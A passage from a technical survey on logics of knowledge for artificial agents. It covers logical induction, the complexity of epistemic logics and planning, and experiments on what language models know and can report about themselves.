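The combined trader's gains add up to less than $1, so it cannot exploit the market. If any single trader could, the combined trader could too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's orders.

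### A distant digit of π

Let the nth sentence state that the digit of π at position Ack(n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function. The sentences are short, but Ack grows so fast that Ack(4) is already far too large to write out, so no one could compute the digits by day n.

Suppose the agent first priced each of these sentences at 6 cents. A trader could keep buying shares at that price. If one digit in ten is a 7, a thousand shares would cost $60 and pay about $100. To limit its risk, the trader never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled bets, so it may have to wait an extremely long time between purchases. But it can continue indefinitely, so its gains have no upper limit. If the price stayed at 15 cents, another trader could profit by selling. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth sentence on day n therefore approaches 10 cents. It moves to $1 or $0 much later, when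 deduction reaches the digit.

This conclusion assumes that no trader can pick out in advance a set of these digits where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has even proved that 7s make up a tenth of all the digits of π.

If a trader can find a pattern, the prices come to reflect it before deduction confirms it. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but the run may take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of the claim about input n approaches $1 as n grows. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's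 unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

In the chain example, r is true in every remaining world as soon as the three premises are on the list. A trader can then profit whenever a share of r costs less than $1, so the price has to approach $1. The agent is not logically omniscient because its prices can take time to adjust, even though the method of valuing shares applies all of propositional logic at once.

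### Prices of sentences about prices

The agent can also set prices for claims about its own prices, such as "on day n, the price of φ is between 60 and 70 cents". The introspection theorem covers any sequence of such claims that a program can write down in polynomial time. The agent's probability for a claim is close to 1 if the price lies inside the stated range by more than a small margin, and close to 0 if it lies outside by more than that margin. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero as the days pass. Like Williamson's observer, who had a margin for error about the height of a tree, the agent has a margin for error about its own prices, because it cannot reliably tell on which side of a boundary a very close price falls.

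That margin is what protects it from paradox. For each day n, let χ be a sentence provably equivalent to "on day n, χ costs less than 50 cents". Someone who knew the exact price could make money at any price:

| Price of χ on day n | χ is | A share pays | Profitable order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | true | $1 | buy, for a gain of 60 cents |
| 49.9 cents | true | $1 | buy, for a gain of 50.1 cents |
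| 50 cents | false | nothing | sell, for a gain of 50 cents |
| 60 cents | false | nothing | sell, for a gain of 60 cents |

The continuity rule excludes a trader that buys at every price below 50 cents and sells at every other price, because such a trader would leave the agent with no stable price. A permitted trader might buy a whole share at 40 cents, a tenth of a share at 49 cents and nothing at 50 cents, then sell gradually larger amounts as the price rises. If a permitted trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there is some price in between at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows.

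The price can't be exactly 50 cents every day, because every χ would then be false and a trader could sell one share a day at 50 cents without ever paying out. The price has to be slightly below 50 cents on some days and not on others, without any pattern that a polynomial-time trader could exploit. Another theorem in the paper implies that the proportion of true sentences among the first n comes arbitrarily close to one half again and again. If the threshold in χ is 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents and the proportion repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 80%.

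Bolander's proof does not apply to a logical inductor. His agent either believes the knower sentence or does not, and whenever it does not believe a sentence, negative introspection makes it believe that it does not. The probability a logical inductor assigns to χ gets so close to the boundary that the inductor remains unsure which side the probability is on.

### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor also has expectations about its future prices. For any suitable sequence of sentences, today's price approaches the price the agent expects to assign on a given later day. It therefore does not keep pricing a sentence at 30 cents while expecting to price it at 60 cents tomorrow.

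The self-trust theorem is stronger. Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it gives φ a probability of at least about 95% on that supposition, even if it otherwise considers φ unlikely. Löb's theorem does not prevent this trust, because the agent doesn't have to prove that its later beliefs will be right.

An exact version of the theorem would be false. Suppose χ states that its own price will be below 50 cents on a certain future day. If the agent assumes that the price will be exactly 50 cents, it should conclude that χ is false, even though its future self will think χ as likely as not. If it assumes only that the price will be very close to 50 cents, it should give χ a probability of about one half. The theorem avoids the false case by giving gradually less weight to future prices as they approach the boundary, just as traders have to reduce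 their orders.

The agent trusts its axioms in a similarly limited way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the agent is nearly certain by day n that no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic. Its probability that no proof of any length does so never approaches 1, since the axioms cannot prove their own consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a program could achieve the first result by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction, but such a program would trust inconsistent theories for a long time. If a program can efficiently list inconsistent theories, a logical inductor promptly learns to distrust them, even when the shortest contradiction is very long.

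### Guarantees without dates

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so it could price "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent for the first billion days. The criterion therefore doesn't limit the size of the agent's errors on any particular day.

A designer cannot fix this by calculating how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and compute a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence was a theorem. We could then search in parallel for a proof of φ and for a margin at which the price of φ was more than that margin below $1 after the computed day. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below $1, so one of the two searches always succeeds. Like full negative introspection, this would decide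 provability in arithmetic, which no program can do. Therefore, no logical inductor for arithmetic has a computable bound of this kind.

The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. To set each day's prices, it tries one list of prices after another, checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences being priced. With 100 sentences, each list has to be checked against 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say they do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no program can carry out but which shares its basic idea with practical methods that combine many predictors. The comparison supports studying logical inductors, but it is not yet a reason to expect a fast approximation that keeps their guarantees.

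Another limitation is that the algorithm assigns probabilities to more and more sentences whether or not anyone needs them, so an agent cannot direct its effort towards an urgent question. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis found the same problem when useless tautologies filled their program's memory.

These limits matter for a use that *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate treats an opponent it has nearly finished analysing the same as one it has not begun to analyse. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the sentence "the opponent will cooperate" and update it while the search for a proof continues, which would give the program something to act on when its time ran out. But the program would then be relying on the probability of one sentence on one day, about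 which the theorems guarantee nothing.

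## Choosing a model for artificial agents

A program with a deadline cannot rely on guarantees that set no time limit. Its designer needs to know how much computation a model of knowledge requires, as well as what the model lets an agent know. For Hintikka's operators, complexity theorists have worked out much of the computational requirement exactly.

### What the standard logics cost

The costs concern satisfiability, the question of whether a sentence is true at some world of some model. A program that can answer this question can also draw conclusions. In the chain example, r follows from the premises if and only if no world makes all three premises true and r false. Halpern and Moses (1992), in *A Guide to Completeness and Complexity for Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, give these results for S5, the logic of Zoe's example:

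| Language | Difficulty of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| One agent | NP-complete |
| Several agents | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents, with distributed knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents, with common knowledge | complete for exponential time |

Deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is satisfiable is NP-complete, and adding one S5 agent leaves the problem in the same class. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but the best known methods for finding one take exponential time in the worst case.

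Perfect introspection keeps the single-agent case relatively easy. An S5 agent knows the same things in every world it considers possible. So a satisfiable sentence with ten uses of K is true in a model with at most eleven worlds: one where the sentence holds, and one counterexample for each thing the agent does not know. With two agents, what one knows can vary across the worlds the other considers possible, and the number of worlds multiplies with each level of nesting. A program can examine them one branch at a time, which saves memory but may take a very long time.

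Reasoning about weaker agents can take less computation. In *On the complexity of epistemic reasoning*, Vardi (1989) varied the assumptions about agents' reasoning power and found that the problem of reasoning about their knowledge was always in NP or PSPACE. The complexity rises from NP to PSPACE when agents can combine distinct items of knowledge, for example when an agent that knows φ and knows ψ also knows φ ∧ ψ.

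If a model imposes no closure, reasoning about its agents is no harder than reasoning in propositional logic. Halpern and Pucella prove this for stored lists, algorithms, and the most permissive awareness and impossible-worlds models. A program can treat "the agent knows φ" as an atom with no connection to φ. But this works because the logic places almost no constraints on knowledge, so positive and negative introspection fail along with closure.

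These results measure how much work it takes to reason about the agents. A robot that uses the logic to reason about other agents has to do this work itself.

### Planning to find something out

Most robots need to act on what they know, and some actions are worth taking only for the information they provide. Epistemic planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from one state of knowledge to another. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, explains it with a father who has to collect his daughter's birthday present from one of two nearby post offices but does not know which one has the parcel.

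The father's state consists of two worlds, one for each office. The plan "if the parcel is at the first office, go there, and otherwise go to the second" would succeed in both worlds, but he cannot follow it because he doesn't know where the parcel is. A planner must therefore base each action on what the father will know when he takes it. He could instead go to the first office, try to collect the parcel, and continue to the second if it is not there.

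He could also phone a clerk at the first office. Bolander models the call as an action with three events: the clerk says yes, says no, or says that she does not know. Each event has a precondition. For example, the clerk can say yes only if she knows that the parcel is there. After an action, the new worlds are all the pairs of an old world and an event whose precondition was true in that world. An agent confuses two pairs exactly when it confuses both their old worlds and their events.

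If the clerk knows what is in her office, the first world pairs only with "yes" and the second only with "no". The father hears the answer, so he can tell the resulting worlds apart. Before calling, he can work out that he will learn where the parcel is, but he can't work out what the answer will be.

The same method also works when the goal includes keeping a secret. Bolander assumes that people observe an action only if they are there when it happens. From the goal "the present is wrapped and the daughter does not know that her father has it", a planner can derive that the father has to wrap the present at the post office if the daughter is at home.

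### Where planning becomes undecidable

Because each action pairs worlds with events, the number of worlds can grow without limit. Guillaume Aucher and Bolander proved in 2013 that no program can decide in general whether a plan exists. This holds even with only two agents and actions that change nothing except knowledge.

Researchers then looked for restrictions that would make the problem solvable, such as allowing only preconditions without nested knowledge, like "the clerk knows where the parcel is", and no actions that change the world. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, shows that these restrictions are not enough. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which no program can solve in general. Each tile in a given set has one string of digits on top and another below, and the problem is to decide whether some sequence of tiles from the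 set, with repeats allowed, produces the same string in both rows. For example, placing a tile with 1 over 10 before a tile with 01 over 1 gives 101 in both rows.

Achilleos translates the tiles into actions. The first actions in a plan add tiles, storing the digits of each row as a chain of worlds. Later actions remove matching digits from the ends of the two chains, and the goal is to remove everything. A plan exists if and only if the tiles have a matching sequence.

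This result does not hold for a single agent with negative introspection. In S5, all the agent's worlds are accessible from one another, so an action that affects only knowledge can only remove worlds. A plan therefore never needs more steps than there were worlds at the start, and the problem is NP-complete. Without negative introspection, a single agent's worlds can form the chains that store the digits, and the problem is again undecidable. Negative introspection is hard for a limited reasoner to achieve, but here it makes planning easier. Achilleos's agents are logically omniscient in either case, so the result does not show that slow reasoners are harder to plan for.

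Several other restrictions also make the problem solvable:

| Restriction | Whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects do not mention knowledge | decidable |
| Preconditions do not mention knowledge, and actions do not change the world | PSPACE-complete |
| Actions are limited to certain types, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |
| No two preconditions can be true together | decidable |
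| The plan has a maximum length | decidable |

Even under the first restriction, the search can be enormous. One known bound on its running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows by one with each level of nesting in the goal.

Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, make planning decidable by limiting how far agents can reason about one another, instead of restricting the actions. They add a commutativity axiom to S5: if one agent knows that a second knows φ, then the second knows that the first knows φ. The axiom excludes some ordinary situations. If the father secretly watches the clerk read the label on his parcel, he knows that she knows where it is going, but she does not know that he knows. Burigana and colleagues therefore also study weaker versions of the axiom, and they show that two established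 planning systems, interpreted as systems about knowledge, already satisfy the original one.

### From a robot bartender to a competition

Bolander told Muehlhauser in 2014 that he knew of no industrial or governmental use of agents that reason about their own knowledge. He considered a robot bartender by Ron Petrick and Mary Ellen Foster the most successful attempt so far. The robot serves several customers, and when it does not know what someone wants, it plans to ask. Its designers used a heavily restricted form of first-order epistemic logic so that it would run at an acceptable speed.

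Such systems often store known sentences instead of worlds. Bolander points out that a list of sentences grows as the agent learns, while a set of worlds shrinks. A list suits a bartender who has to remember many orders. But some of these planners forbid stored sentences with "or", so they can't store the father's starting information that the parcel is at the first office or the second.

Research on general planners has continued. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) uses graph neural networks, which learn from networks of connected items, to guide the search. Progress has been hard to compare because planners handle different fragments of the logic and often use incompatible languages to describe problems. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) provides a common language. The International Epistemic Planning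 Competition scheduled its first track for a planning conference in Dublin in June and July 2026.

In another blocks-world example, from Burigana and Fabiano, a mechanical arm sees three stacks from above and knows there are four blocks. It sees only the top block of each stack, so it considers three worlds possible, one for each block that might be hiding the fourth. Other agents watch from the sides, and the arm can reason about which of them can see the hidden block.

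Such planners can still be useful even though the general problem is undecidable. Bolander compares epistemic planning to description logics, which represent and classify terminology, such as the vocabulary of medicine. Researchers began work on description logics in the early 1980s, and efficient programs for expressive versions appeared about twenty years later. Those programs work well on large databases, although their worst-case running time is doubly exponential. The comparison gives a reason for patience, but description logics started from decidable problems, whereas researchers must first restrict epistemic planning to make it decidable.

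### Whether agents need general claims about their beliefs

One advantage of operators is that reasoning with them is decidable, but planning weakens this advantage. When a planner has to consider what two agents know, the planning problem can be undecidable even with propositional operators, so a designer has to restrict the system whichever approach she chooses.

The better argument for operators is that many agents don't need the claims that operators can't express. The mechanical arm can express its ignorance about the hidden block in three sentences, one for each visible block. A general claim would be shorter but would add nothing. Quantifying over objects also helps. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) combines planning with logics that can express "some clerk knows where the parcel is". Planning in this framework is decidable for a single agent, and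 for several agents if no precondition mentions knowledge.

These methods cover a known list of objects and properties, but they do not generalise over sentences, which the robot that knows nothing about the striped block seems to need to do. A defender of operators can reply that the robot's program can search its memory for the block's name and ask for help if it finds nothing. The robot then behaves correctly without storing any belief about its ignorance.

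This works if the robot only has to ask immediately. It doesn't help a robot that has to tell a colleague what it is missing, or infer that another robot with the same records also knows nothing about the block. Ole has a similar need when he decides to question only Bill about cool jazz. An agent that delegates work often has to judge what others know without first learning all of it.

A designer should therefore start with operators and a search procedure, and add a predicate restricted to protected sentences if the agent must reason about collections of beliefs that nobody can list in advance. Neither side of the dispute is right about every agent, because the choice depends on what the agent has to do.

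Language models, the programs behind current chatbots, fit neither design. They can write "some of my beliefs are probably false" or a version of the knower sentence as easily as any other English sentence. A model that writes a contradiction does not go on to assert everything, because its assertions are not closed under logical consequence. This lack of closure has the usual drawback that the model's general statements about itself may have no effect on its other answers.

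### Whether reasoning effort has a usable measure

Planning also provides a test for measures of effort. It is undecidable even when preconditions have a modal depth (the nesting of "knows") of only 1. Limiting the number of actions makes it decidable, even though this doesn't restrict nesting. Achilleos suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure of difficulty, although Arthaud and Rinard showed that it fits the muddy-children puzzle well.

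For language models, the obvious measure of reasoning effort is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model writes before answering. The model makes one pass through its network for each token. A designer can count tokens, limit them, and measure how long each takes. Unlike Rasmussen's costs for rules, the count includes failed attempts. If a model looks for the factors of 8051 by trial division, every unsuccessful division it writes out adds to the total.

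A token count misses reasoning inside a single pass. A model that reads the three premises of the chain example and immediately answers that r is true has written no intermediate steps, though it must have computed something. The same inference can also take ten tokens or a hundred, depending on how the model phrases it. Token counts are therefore useful for setting deadlines and comparing resource use on one system, but they do not measure how difficult a conclusion is in general or show which inference a model failed to make.

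### What a language model explicitly knows

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the text so far, they determine the probability of each possible next token. There are at least three ways to decide whether such a model knows φ, and each corresponds to a position from the logics:

| Test for knowing φ | Corresponding position | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
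| The information in the weights settles φ | implicit knowledge | nobody can list what the weights settle |
| The model gives φ as an immediate answer | algorithmic knowledge with a time limit | the answer may depend on the wording |
| The model reaches φ after writing out its reasoning | knowledge after some steps | the answer depends on how much it may write |

On the first test, a model whose weights contain the rules of arithmetic knows the factors of every number, so the test is as uninformative here as it was for the eavesdropper. The test can also be too strict, because training text contains errors. A model might have ended up with the same weights even if some of the claims it learned were false. By Halpern and Moses's definition of a processor's knowledge, the model then does not know those claims, even when they are true.

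A language model's immediate answer is easier to observe. Its fixed number of layers limits the computation before the first token, much as a designer can stop a knowledge algorithm after a set time. But the model's algorithm is not sound in Halpern and Pucella's sense, because language models sometimes give confident wrong answers. A model may also answer the same question differently when it is worded differently, so its algorithm takes a particular wording as input, and no logic of sentences will describe it exactly.

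The third test resembles step logic, because a language model that writes "so q is true" can use that line to infer r. Unlike a step-logic agent, the model usually writes only a few of the available conclusions, and training influences which ones. That influence is somewhat like the notion of relevance that Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis planned to add, but the lines the model writes may still be irrelevant or even invalid.

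The last two tests should be kept separate, because a designer may need either. A model that has to warn a driver has no time to write a page of reasoning first, but a model that checks contracts overnight can be judged on its answer after reasoning. In both cases, a useful claim that the model can answer a question correctly includes a limit on the number of tokens it may use.

### Consequences that models miss

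The distinction also helps to interpret experiments on whether models accept the consequences of what they have learned. The reversal curse, a well-known result from 2023, concerns closure under logical equivalence. Lukas Berglund and his colleagues trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models could not then answer questions that gave B and asked for A. Models did much better when the statement was in the prompt. Other researchers later reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text, so it is not a fixed limit of language models.

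In work released in 2024 and revised in 2025, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans tested something closer to the chain example. They trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. They then asked the models where the person's spouse was born, which requires both facts.

| How the model received the two facts | Written reasoning | Result |
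|---|---|---|
| In separate training documents | allowed | could combine them |
| In separate training documents | not allowed | no better than chance |
| Together in one document or in the prompt | not allowed | could combine them |

The failure was also narrower than the second row suggests, because models could sometimes answer immediately when one of the two facts was invented and the other was a real one they had learned in their original training.

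These models lacked closure when judged by their immediate answers, because they knew both facts but not the consequence. They did have closure for this short inference when judged by their written reasoning. The pattern also partly resembles the frames of mind that Hawke and colleagues describe, as if the models held facts from separate documents in separate frames, but frames do not explain why a real fact is easier to combine than an invented one.

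Both models are much older than the strongest systems of 2026, so the experiment cannot show how often current models miss such a consequence. It does show that a fair test must control where the model learned the premises and how much it may write, because changing either can turn complete failure into success.

### Reports about internal states

Experiments on self-knowledge are also hard to interpret because a model can describe itself accurately without examining itself. Its training data may have included descriptions of similar models, or the model may infer its state from its own earlier answers, as an outside observer could.

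In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested whether language models have knowledge of themselves that an outsider would not have. They asked 21 open models about grammar and about which words were likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to the text. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model. The models were often right about grammar, but Song and her colleagues found no evidence that they had such access.

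In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a different method, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes. While a model processes text, each layer of its network produces numbers called activations. Lindsey identified a pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as "all caps", and added it to the model's activations while the model was answering. He had told the model that someone might inject a thought this way, and he asked whether it noticed one. In control trials, he injected nothing.

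Some models noticed the injection and named the concept. In the "all caps" example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before it had written anything about capital letters, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. It also described the thought as overly intense, which the paper warns may be an embellishment encouraged by the prompt.

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 identified injections in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms. In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, that would mean about 20 reports, nearly all of them correct, and about 80 injections that the model failed to identify. The reports are therefore reliable, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that nothing was injected.

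Critics have proposed simpler explanations, such as that an injection might just make a model more inclined to answer yes to anything. Control trials cannot rule this out because they contain no disturbance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites 2025 work by Godet in which a model still detected injections more often than chance on a task without a yes-or-no answer. It also cites a 2026 study by Lederman and Mahowald, who repeated the experiment with open models and examined whether the text merely looks improbable to a model in its altered state. On that explanation, the model would notice that something is odd without noticing that it has a particular thought.

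*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar objection, that models that detect injections could not reliably distinguish them from matching changes to the input text. If so, the models would only be detecting anomalies in general. That might be useful to an engineer, but it is a much weaker form of self-knowledge than recognising the source of a thought.

The same paper found signs of detection that don't appear in a model's answers. A model computes a score for each candidate token before choosing one. In an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, these scores reflected earlier injections even though the model normally denied them when it answered. The signal was stronger in the middle of the network and weakened in the final layers. Training can bring out more of this ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a 2026 study by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount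 of additional training raised the detection rate to as much as 95.5%. The trained models named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in that training, with no false alarms.

Whether the Qwen model is introspective depends on what counts as its belief. If its scores express a belief that there was an injection, and its answer expresses a belief that it has no such belief, the model violates David Israel's axiom that an agent who believes φ does not also believe that it does not believe φ. If only its answers count, the model has one false belief but does not violate the axiom.

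### Accurate reports and logical introspection

None of these experiments tests introspection as the logics define it. Positive introspection requires that whenever an agent knows something, it also knows that it knows it, by whatever means. A robot could satisfy this by looking up its own records or through some inner sense. Lindsey's experiments concern how a model's report comes about, and an injected concept such as "all caps" is not a sentence that a model could know. However well a model detects such concepts, the result cannot establish or refute either introspection principle.

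Researchers could test introspection directly by recording a model's immediate answers to many questions, then asking it in separate conversations whether it could answer each one correctly without writing anything down. Positive introspection fails where the model can answer but says it cannot, and negative introspection fails where it cannot answer but says it can. Repeating the test with written reasoning allowed would give separate results for the third test of knowledge, since a model may be accurate about one kind of knowledge and not the other.

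Comparing these predictions with another model's would show whether their accuracy depends on special access, as in the study by Song and her colleagues. Some uses do not need special access. For example, a program that has to decide when to consult a database needs to predict its own mistakes, and a prediction based on general experience with similar programs is as good as one based on special access. Special access matters more if a designer wants a model to report something that no outsider could infer, such as a state that has not yet affected its behaviour.

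### The approaches compared

No single model suits every agent, and Halpern and Pucella add that the same ignorance can look different from different viewpoints. If Alice cannot tell that a prime number is prime, an awareness model describes her from the viewpoint of someone who knows the answer, while an impossible-worlds model describes the question as she sees it, still open. The table compares what each approach offers a designer.

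| Approach | Competence allowed | Self-knowledge allowed | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds with operators | every consequence | perfect introspection, but no claims about all beliefs | NP-complete for one S5 agent; planning undecidable for two | proving that an agent lacks information; planning within a solvable fragment |
| Stored list or algorithm | whatever the list contains or the algorithm returns | answers to queries about itself, if they finish | the algorithm's own running time | programs whose code the designer can read |
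| Awareness | consequences that the agent is aware of | negative introspection for sentences it is aware of | a choice of awareness set for each world | missing concepts; an adversary with an unknown method |
| Impossible worlds | anything from no closure to full closure | can know that a settled question is open to it | a choice of impossible worlds | open questions in mathematics |
| Steps or levels of effort | more consequences with more effort | in step logic, dated claims about past ignorance | time and memory for unneeded conclusions | deadlines; models that write out their reasoning |
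| Predicate with protected sentences | every consequence, for protected sentences | general claims about regular beliefs | no general decision procedure | agents that learn or delegate |
| Weaker logic, such as K3 | every consequence in the weaker logic | factivity and self-trust for all sentences | loss of some classical proofs | agents that must handle unrestricted claims about knowledge |
| Logical induction | provable patterns, eventually | its own probabilities, within a margin | far too slow to run | theory of uncertainty about mathematics |
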